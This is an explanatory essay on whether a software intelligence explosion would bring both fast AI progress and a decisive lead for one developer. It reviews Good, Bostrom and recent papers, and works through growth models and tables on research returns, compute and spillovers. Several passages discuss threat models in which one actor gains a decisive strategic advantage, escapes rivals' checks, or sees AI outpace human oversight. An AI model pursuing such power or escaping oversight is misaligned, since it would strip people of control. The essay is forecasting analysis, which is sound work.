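# Would a software intelligence explosion cause both fast AI progress and a decisive lead for one developer?

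## What does the claim say, and what does it assume?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical run of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and each improvement brings the next one sooner, while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay the same. This could be dangerous because AI might improve faster than governments, companies and safety researchers can react, or because one developer might get so far ahead that no rival or government could restrain it.

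Some writers think the dangers of fast AI progress and a decisive lead for one developer would occur together or not at all. If the gains from automated research outweigh the effort needed to produce them, progress accelerates, and for the same reason whoever starts first gets further and further ahead. On that view, a forecaster who lists fast progress and a decisive lead as separate risk factors is counting the same risk twice. The view may be right, but it rests on several assumptions, some of which have little to do with how fast AI improves.

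### Basic concepts

AI software means everything in an AI system except the chips: the algorithms, the training methods, the data and the programs around the model. "Compute" means the chips and the calculation they supply. Better software can let the same chips run more copies of a model or train a more capable one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) admit in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it is unclear how to weigh these two gains on a single scale, so any statement about the "level" of AI software is somewhat imprecise.

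AI software research involves a lot of trial and error. Someone proposes a change, such as a new way of filtering training data, writes the code and tries it on a small model. Researchers test the changes that help on larger models, and those that still help go into the next big training run, which can take three months or more. The chips used for these tests are called experimental compute. AI companies also need chips to train the final model and to run the AI systems that now write most of their code. A shortage of experimental compute is one of the main reasons to doubt that software progress could accelerate on its own.

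The returns to software research, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, better software also increases research effort. Progress then fades if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, without new chips or extra staff. This is called self-sustaining acceleration.

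A fast takeoff packs years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into months. It usually involves self-sustaining acceleration, but it doesn't have to. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, point out that replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster in one step, with no acceleration afterwards. They would still call that an intelligence explosion, whereas Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as a necessary condition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term even more strictly, only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. So authors who disagree about whether an "intelligence explosion" is likely may have different events in mind.

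A developer's lead can also be measured in two ways. The time lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability lead is the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's at the same moment. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, which Chan and colleagues take as the recent rate for training, a leader nine months ahead is two doublings ahead, a capability lead of four to one. If the leader then spends nine months improving ten times as fast, and the follower takes the same path nine months later, the time lead is still nine months, but the capability lead grows to twenty doublings, or about a million to one. This arithmetic accounts for much of the claim's appeal. Much of the case against the claim concerns whether the follower would stay nine months behind.

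Spillover is any way a leader's advances reach rivals, including publication, staff moves, imitation, theft, and training a model on the leader's outputs. A lead is decisive if it is large and lasting enough for the leader to overpower rivals or escape their checks.

A common cause makes two outcomes occur together although neither produces the other. For example, a hard winter raises both heating bills and the number of broken hips, but the bills don't cause the fractures. In the claim about AI, high returns to research are the common cause of fast progress and a decisive lead for one developer, so anyone who treated these outcomes as unrelated would underestimate the chance of getting both.

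### From Good to Bostrom

The idea began as a claim about speed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design better ones, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In the paper's famous passage, he wrote that this would leave "the intelligence of man" behind, but he did not mention rival developers.

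Cunningham and colleagues dispute "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design its successor, progress may slow because new ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. AI research could therefore be fully automated without causing an intelligence explosion.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about how fast a mind would improve if it reinvested its gains in itself. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still treated the speed of improvement separately from whether an explosion would be local, inside one project, or distributed over many.

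The philosopher Nick Bostrom linked fast AI progress to a decisive lead in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, which is a higher bar than escaping the checks of rivals. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the argument in the reading guide *Superintelligence 7*: a project gains this advantage if its lead over the others is big enough, and a faster takeoff makes the lead bigger. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff took less time than that, the leader's would finish before the next project's began.

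Bostrom also thought that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, even if their takeoffs overlap. The present claim developed from this argument. But speed was only one of the factors Bostrom listed as affecting the gap between projects. Others included the diffusion of ideas, regulation or seizure of the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once the lead is large enough.

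The term "fast takeoff" now mostly refers to what Bostrom called a "moderate" takeoff, which took months or years, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the same guide. Bostrom's own "fast" takeoff lasted minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider that version very unlikely, because compute is limited and a new model takes about three months to train. If takeoff lasts many months, close rivals will be partway through their own takeoffs, so the argument for a decisive lead has to show that acceleration widens the gap during that time.

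Grace's guide also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and because it will usually sell or lease what it has. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. That figure is now too high for a developer spending a hundred billion dollars, which by the same arithmetic would need only a hundredfold jump. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could well give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but they disagreed about whether such changes would happen.

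The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different challenge in a 2019 post for AI Impacts, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The post responds to the standard objection to Bostrom, which is that growth will be continuous, trade and theft will spread it among many projects, and coalitions will form against whoever is in front. Kokotajlo argues that one actor could still gain a decisive lead during a gradual takeoff. If he is right, such a lead can have causes other than an explosion, so forecasters can't rule it out just by ruling out an explosion.

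### Who asserts the whole claim now

The most prominent recent statement of the claim is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They argue that preliminary evidence makes a software-driven explosion possible. They illustrate its scale with OpenAI, which alone has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two figures gives roughly twenty million researchers' worth of daily work, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's models, and it measures only labour.

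They weigh this against four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as training runs. They judge that the evidence on these frictions is mixed but leaves a coherent path to an explosion.

The paper discusses leads only briefly. Chan and colleagues write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. GovAI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, makes the broader claim that an explosion "could transform modest AI capability leads into decisive ones". The two claims differ because a state with a military lead already has armed forces and intelligence services that can use AI, while a lead in AI capability might belong to a company that has neither. Chan and colleagues also grant that the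 spread of capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power, and that gains in fields where defence has the advantage could even add to stability.

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, make a similar claim about firms. They say that even AI providers separated by "relatively small gaps in technical skill" could end up with large gaps in capabilities and in power over the world. They say this in a list of possible consequences at the end of their paper. The paper's mathematics describes feedback within AI research but doesn't model competing developers or the gap between them. In their rough calibration, the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

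Both papers argue at length that fast progress is possible, but they only assert the decisive lead, in a sentence or two. Both treat that lead as one of several consequences of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues list capabilities outpacing society, loss of human oversight and the erosion of checks on power as distinct harms of one event. That fits the idea of a common cause, but harms with a common cause can still occur separately.

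Davidson and colleagues come closer to the full claim. They argue that whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms could run a software explosion faster and reach advanced capabilities first. If the explosion is large enough for the front-runner to pull very far ahead, power could then gather in one country, or even one company. On their account, this link between speed and concentration is particular to software explosions. If an explosion also needed better chips or more chip factories, power would be more widely distributed, even though progress could eventually become extremely fast. Better chips would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms hold parts of the semiconductor supply chain, and more factories would involve much of the world's industrial base.

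Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a bolder forecast in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts a century of military advances in less than a decade, with the leaders' economies far outperforming the rest. But those leaders are nations, so even if he is right, one developer would not necessarily dominate its domestic competitors.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, derives a condition under which growth becomes faster than exponential when research in one sector raises productivity in others. This is evidence about whether AI progress would be fast, but not about whether one developer would gain a decisive lead.

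### The links in the argument

To get from automated research to a decisive lead, five things have to be true.

1. Returns are high enough. With AI doing the research, r must exceed 1, and stay there long enough for the pace to rise a great deal. It cannot stay there forever, because software will eventually run into physical and computational limits.

2. Compute does not stop the loop. Better software multiplies the number of AI researchers, but it does not add a single chip. If useful experiments need ever more computing power, the extra researchers will spend their time waiting for it.

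3. The gap widens. Acceleration describes how one developer's software improves. The follower may be accelerating too, and whether the ratio between them grows depends on how each one's progress responds to its own level.

4. Rivals cannot copy fast enough. Spillovers shorten the time lead, and a leader whose discoveries leak within weeks may move very fast without getting away from anyone.

5. The gap confers power. Grace notes that an AI could outperform the rest of humanity in total and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties might control its copies. New weapons and industries also need physical experiments, materials and supply chains, which Chan and colleagues count among the reasons why even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much.

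High returns and sufficient compute are enough for fast progress. A decisive lead also requires that the gap between developers widens, that copying fails, and that the result is power over rivals. Treating fast progress and a decisive lead as a single risk factor therefore assumes that these three further conditions almost always hold when software progress explodes, and that an actor rarely gets a decisive lead by a slower route.

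## How could AI research speed itself up without more chips?

The threshold r = 1 comes from a model that economists use to explain ordinary economic growth. Over the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially, yet income per person grew at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that each advance takes more research than the one before. The economist Charles Jones built this into a growth model in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the same model to AI software. Economists call such models "semi-endogenous" because research drives growth, but growth keeps its pace only if the number of researchers keeps rising for reasons outside the model. With AI that does research, the supply of researchers would be determined within the model.

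### The model with human researchers

Let A be the level of AI software and E the research effort going into it, such as the number of people at work. The model gives the amount by which A improves per unit of time:

dA/dt = a × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here, a is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 50% faster.

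The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = a × E^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A slows further growth by about 16%. Growth stays steady only if extra researchers make up for this, in which case A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. r is the same ratio measured against cumulative effort instead of current effort. When effort grows exponentially, the two double equally often, so r = λ/β. Economists can therefore estimate r before AI does any research, by comparing software growth with growth in research effort.

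### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Count as one "doubling" of software any improvement that is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers on those chips. Effort is then proportional to A, and putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Improving the software now has two opposite effects on its growth rate. It supplies more researchers, an effect measured by λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, an effect measured by β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

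Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling will need more papers because the easy ones have already been written. The two researchers will take three months if it needs six papers, but only a month and a half if it needs three.

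| Regime | r | Papers needed for each doubling | Months taken by each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzling | 0.63 | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 |
| Steady | 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Accelerating | 1.7 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of AI researchers exactly doubles each time. In the accelerating row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the times add up to eight months, when the software would become infinitely good. Nobody expects that to happen. Something outside the equation, such as a limit on how good software can get, has to stop the process first.

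### Why full automation is not enough

Every row of the table describes fully automated research, including the row where progress slows down. Automation alone only gives progress a boost, by suddenly raising E.

Software progress can be fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings improve software roughly 30-fold in under a year, which they think may be similar to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

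Even when r starts above 1, acceleration may be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". For example, if training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then reducing that process's compute to zero would halve the total. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

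A more basic problem is that the standard model treats λ as a constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress up by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). However many engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. At any moment there is a limit to how much research people or machines can usefully do in parallel, and raising that limit also takes research, such as developing software that lets teams of AI agents divide up a project.

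If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises no faster than the technology, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate. On Trammell's account, r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs, and hardly anyone has studied the missing parameter. AI researchers may well be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. That could raise the limit a great deal when research is automated, but would not remove it.

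### How fast would it be?

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assign values to the standard model's parameters and simulate the results. In their scenario, an AI developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The developer's compute stays constant, and it never pauses to do safety work, get legal advice or let its staff catch up.

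The simulation differs from the simple model in two ways. First, experiments need chips as well as labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that the two contribute equally and that labour can partly make up for a lack of chips, though critics dispute the second assumption. Since only labour grows, each doubling of AI researchers brings half the benefit it would in the simple model. With their central values, λ falls from 0.6 to an effective 0.3, which they call p. With β at 0.25, r is then 1.2, compared with 2.4 without the adjustment for experiments. Second, software has a ceiling, and r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling.

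Each run of the simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' estimates and a growth model |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | One estimate from computer vision, adjusted five times |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
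| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumption |

In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. Within four months, the figures were 41% and 12%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with software and chips both contributing. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so fitting three years into one through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

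The simulated one-year results are almost exactly what a constant pace would produce. If the pace of progress jumped on the day of automation and then stayed the same, the range of initial speed-ups would give about a 60% chance of at least a sixfold pace, and about a 17% chance of the twentyfold pace needed for ten years of progress in one. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters much more in the four-month window, where a constant pace would give about a 21% chance of three years of progress, compared with 41% in the simulation, and no chance of ten.

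So the well-known 60% is mostly an estimate of how much a sudden abundance of AI labour would help, and it gives little information about whether progress would then speed itself up. At the central values the feedback is weak, because each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Even with r at 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

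### How much of this is guesswork?

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden draw on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers about the same scenario averaged a fivefold speed-up of AI progress overall. If software accounts for half of progress, that means a tenfold speed-up of software. When the researchers considered each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28-fold. The growth model gives 15-fold. They settled on eightfold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. Halving or doubling that estimate would halve or double the speed of the whole explosion.

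They know of no good evidence for λ. The equal splits between software and chips, and between labour and experiments, are also assumptions. Their range for r implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first, whereas Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. These estimates hardly conflict, given how uncertain they are.

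The forecast is too cautious in assuming a fixed supply of chips, because developers would probably keep adding more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* simulates an economy in which higher output also funds more research. In that simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. That result depends on much more than software, so it doesn't show whether software alone would be enough.

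### How much better could software get?

The least certain input is how much more efficient AI training can become before it reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which they estimate performs about 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They allow for a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

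They then ask how much better than the brain AI could learn. Better teaching material might improve learning by a factor of 3 to 300, and escaping the brain's physical constraints by a factor of 3 to 100. For instance, neurons signal slowly, and the brain, unlike AI models, cannot reuse the same connection in several places. Better learning algorithms and closer coordination between copies would add more. After adjusting for overlap between some of these gains, they put the ceiling at 10^4 to 10^10 times above human learning. Together, the two steps give 6 to 16 factors of ten. The effective compute used in training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as a year of progress.

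Even the bottom of that range is far beyond anything on record. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic training measure fell by a factor of 700, or just under three factors of ten, between 2019 and 2026. Davidson and Houlden reply that the limit on reducing the compute needed for a fixed ability may be much closer than the limit on getting more ability from a fixed amount of compute, and only the second limit matters here. This is reasonable, but it means that the best historical record doesn't measure the kind of progress in question.

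More modestly, Eth and Davidson see no reason for the ceiling to sit just above human level, because humans are just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science and probably not the cleverest possible. This is a reason to expect some room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much. They add that if AI automates research soon, less of that room will have been used up by then, so r is more likely to be above 1.

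Davidson has since found a reason to lower these forecasts. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training data, and developers have obtained much of that data from human experts or from software that people wrote. Once AI surpasses the best humans, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if this proves much harder, Davidson's earlier forecasts were too aggressive. The essay still expects acceleration, arguing that the added difficulty would slow every later step by about the same proportion. Steps that were expected to get shorter would still get shorter if each took 50% longer. In the equation, the constant falls while λ and β stay the same.

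This works only if the handicap is constant. If good data became harder to create as AI improved, β would rise and r would fall. The essay accepts that another obstacle could plausibly block an explosion entirely, because some new algorithms may help only in larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out.

### Training runs take months

In the equations so far, a discovery improves the AI researchers immediately. In practice, many discoveries help only after a developer has trained a new model. If each new generation of AI always took three months to train, progress could not keep accelerating, however high r was.

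Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut its length to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. Progress can keep accelerating as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, so they expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Some improvements, such as better prompts or programs around the model, also need little or no retraining.

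In a companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. One starts from a case in which five doublings of software double the pace of research. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the training time, which uses up a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, the developer would need two with retraining, so retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

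The other estimate, from a spreadsheet model, is much less favourable. Software efficiency in the model doubles every month at the start and reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes about 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about 10 months if it lasts 30. The estimates differ because the 20% figure assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as research gradually sped up, whereas the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives while runs are still long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

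Both the reply and the 20% estimate assume that a run needing half as much computation can finish in half the time. Trammell gives a reason to doubt this. Some calculations in training must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips cannot shorten that sequence. An efficiency gain that reduces the work in each step but not the number of steps may save chips without saving much time. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge a trade-off. If a developer uses efficiency gains to shorten runs, it cannot use the same gains to make the next model a better researcher, and it may not be able to keep shortening runs while keeping r above 1.

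## Why would the same returns widen the gap between leader and rivals?

The growth law describes a single developer. To apply it to a race, suppose two developers have AI systems doing all of their research. They have the same chips and the same values of λ and β, but one started earlier, and neither learns anything from the other. Real developers learn a great deal from each other, but leaving that out shows how research returns alone affect a lead.

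### From one growth rate to two

Call the leader's software level A_L and the follower's A_F, so that the capability lead is A_L / A_F. The logarithm of this ratio is easier to work with, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, and the logarithm of a quantity changes at that quantity's growth rate. This gives:

rate of change of log(A_L / A_F) = growth rate of A_L − growth rate of A_F

As with any two growing quantities, such as bank balances, the gap between leader and follower widens while the leader grows faster and narrows while the leader grows more slowly.

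Under the growth law, each developer's growth rate is a constant times A^(λ−β), where A is the developer's own level and the constant is the same for both. The leader has the higher level, so if the growth rate rises with the level, the leader grows faster and the gap widens. If the growth rate is the same at every level, the gap stays the same, and if it falls as the level rises, the gap narrows.

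Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean growth that rises with the level of software while outside inputs are held fixed. For two isolated developers with equal resources, the gap between them widens under the same condition. This is the strongest argument for treating fast progress and a decisive lead as one risk.

The size of the effect also depends on r. Using a more detailed model of one developer, Tadepalli (2026) shows in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each 1% rise in the level of technology changes the growth rate by β(r − 1)% in the long run. This change is positive if r is above 1, negative if r is below 1, and small if r is near 1.

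The closest published version of the two-party argument is about countries. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, so if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, the ratio will be the same in a century. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if advanced AI made growth faster than exponential. In its illustration, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the American economy would initially grow eight times as fast as the British one. Without trade or copying, the largest economy would end up producing almost everything.

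Forethought calls the argument tentative and raises an objection that also applies to AI developers. If countries trade, the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. In the same way, several followers who pooled their chips and shared their best software would amount to one large developer, but the derivation assumes they don't do this.

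### A three-month head start

Suppose the leader starts at a software level of 1 and takes six months to double it. The follower starts at the same level three months later and progresses in the same way. The table shows the leader's capability lead at various times after the leader starts, depending on whether later doublings get shorter or longer.

| Time taken by each doubling | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 18 |
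|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the last | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Same as the last | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 times the last | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

In the accelerating case, the leader's level after t months is (1 − t/20)^(−1.94) times its starting level, which would become infinite at month 20. By month 18, the leader is at 88 times its starting level and the follower at 15 times. If every doubling took the same time, the leader would be at 8 times and the follower at 5.7 times.

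The lead widens slowly at first and is still less than twofold after a year of acceleration. Most of the widening comes in the last few months, so someone who measured the gap during the first year might reasonably conclude that the race was close.

The time lead is three months throughout the table, because the rival follows the same path as the leader. The capability lead therefore always equals the leader's improvement over the last three months. It grows if that improvement is proportionally larger than the improvement over the three months before.

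Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to a bicycle race in which one rider is 30 seconds ahead of another. On flat ground, the distance between them stays constant. When the leader starts downhill, the distance grows, even though both riders pedal equally hard and remain 30 seconds apart. The essay is about poor countries that adopt AI later than rich ones. In its central scenario, a ten-year delay leaves average incomes in the developing world after 25 years at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

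Whether such a leader has really pulled away depends on what it could do with a large advantage in the three months before a rival matches it.

### What happens at the limits of software

The gap cannot keep widening forever, because software cannot improve without limit. Suppose that in the accelerating example software stops improving after ten doublings, at about 1,000 times its starting level. The leader reaches that limit after 19.4 months, when it is 36 times ahead. The follower reaches it three months later, which ends the capability lead. The leader is more than six times ahead for only about three and a half months.

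A more gradual limit would produce a smaller peak in the gap. If returns decline as software improves, the decline affects the leader first. Once the leader's growth has slowed to the follower's rate, the gap stops widening and then narrows, even if the follower is still accelerating. This can happen long before either of them gets near the ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and a small lead would peak at about that point.

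A higher ceiling allows a larger lead, but it doesn't make the lead permanent. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to get something the follower could not later match, such as control of the chip supply.

### A jump in speed also widens the gap

The worked example makes the aggressive assumption that each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last. Even if r and the gain from parallel labour were both at the top of their ranges, each doubling would take 0.74 times as long. At Davidson and Houlden's central values, each takes about 0.97 times as long, and the three-month lead would grow only from 1.41-fold to 1.46-fold by month 18.

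Tadepalli's estimates also leave it very uncertain how far a leader would get ahead, even though returns (r) are probably above 1. In that model, AI progress must both make automated research more efficient and allow AI to do more of the research tasks, and the weaker effect limits how fast progress goes. The weaker effect is probably efficiency, with a central estimate for r of 1.07 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the long run, growth scales with cumulative research to the power r − 1. If r is 1.07, a tenfold increase in cumulative research would make progress 17% faster, so a follower a fixed number of months behind would be 17% more doublings behind. If r is 2.52, the follower would be 33 times as many doublings behind, and if r is 0.45, about 70% fewer.

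A developer's lead can also grow more directly, because its pace jumps when it first automates its research. If software was doubling every six months, Davidson and Houlden's eightfold jump would make it double about every three weeks. If the leader automated three months before its rival, its software would double four times before the rival automated, and its lead would grow from 1.4-fold to 16-fold. On Davidson and Houlden's central values, acceleration would then raise the pace by only about another tenth before r fell below 1.

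The jump fits the rule about growth and levels because only the leader has software good enough to automate research, so for three months the developer at the higher level also grows faster. The jump doesn't require r to be above 1. In Eth and Davidson's example of slowing progress, with r at 0.7, a leader that automated three months before its rival would be about five times ahead when the rival automated, but its lead would shrink to less than twofold by 300 days after its own automation.

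Coefficient Giving describes the same pattern among countries. If AI's boost to growth is temporary, late adopters will still have the boost after it has faded for early adopters, and the gap will close.

So a fast pace is enough to open a large capability lead, but r determines whether the lead keeps widening afterwards. This makes a widening lead less closely tied to self-sustaining acceleration and more closely tied to fast takeoff, because a sudden jump in speed produces both the lead and the takeoff.

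### When one developer has more chips

So far, both developers have had equal resources. In practice, one may have several times as many chips as another, which increases its supply of AI researchers in proportion. Writing C for a developer's stock of chips, the growth law becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Here A measures efficiency, or how much AI research labour each chip supplies. Suppose two isolated developers start with the same software, but the leader has twice the chips. If r is below 1, both slow down over time, and the ratio between their software levels settles towards a fixed value:

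A_L / A_F → (C_L / C_F)^(r / (1−r))

The exponent comes from adding up repeated rounds of feedback. Doubling the chips doubles research effort, which eventually produces r extra doublings of software. Those raise research effort by another r doublings, which produce r² more doublings of software, then r³, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is r/(1−r). At r = 0.5, the sum 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on comes to one extra doubling. At r = 0.8, it comes to four.

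| r | Long-run software lead from twice the chips | Long-run lead in AI research labour (chips × software) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold | 1,024-fold |

Progress slows down in every row, so none of these cases is an explosion, but a modest advantage in chips still becomes a much larger advantage in software. The effect grows rapidly as r approaches 1. At r = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, so the software gap keeps widening until something outside the equation stops it. So for developers with unequal chips, r = 1 is less of a dividing line than it seems. A world with r = 0.9 could be more unequal than one where r is slightly above 1 but software soon reaches its ceiling.

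The larger gaps in the table could take a long time to develop. If r is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, the follower's software must double about six times before the leader is fourfold ahead, and twelve times before it is eightfold ahead. If the follower's first doubling takes a month, twelve will take nearly two years, because each takes about 11% longer than the last. Rivals could use that time to buy more chips or copy the leader's methods.

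The table also assumes that AI labour is the only input to research. If experiments need chips too, the effect of extra chips depends on whether r already allows for experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a research process that had r = 0.8 with labour alone would have r = 0.4. Twice the chips would then eventually give about a 2.5-fold software lead instead of a 16-fold one. But if r is still 0.8 after allowing for experiments, the lead would be 256-fold, because extra chips add to both labour and experiments. It is therefore hard to forecast leads from an estimate of r without knowing how much experiments contribute to research.

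Unequal chips also change the time lead, which stays constant in the worked example only because the developers have equal resources. With λ at 0.6, a developer with half the chips takes about 1.5 times as long to make the same progress. If the leader completes its explosion in 12 months, a follower who starts at the same time will need about 18. The lag would grow throughout the process, reaching six months by the end, and would add to any head start.

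Davidson and colleagues describe a front-runner with both the most chips and the best initial algorithms, but one developer might have the chips and another the algorithms. If r is above 1, the growth law implies that a chip advantage offsets a software disadvantage equal to the chip ratio raised to the power r/(r−1). A developer with twice the chips grows as fast as a rival whose software is four times as good at r = 2, or 64 times as good at r = 1.2. So unless returns are very high, the developer with the most chips is likely to overtake one that is ahead only in software. This makes an early lead in algorithms less secure than the claim implies, though the danger may just shift to whoever owns the most chips.

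### Leads that feed on revenue and use

A lead in software can also bring in more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a better model earns an AI company more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve the next model. They say this is "self-evidently" happening already. The effect is separate from a software intelligence explosion and could widen the gap whether or not one occurs.

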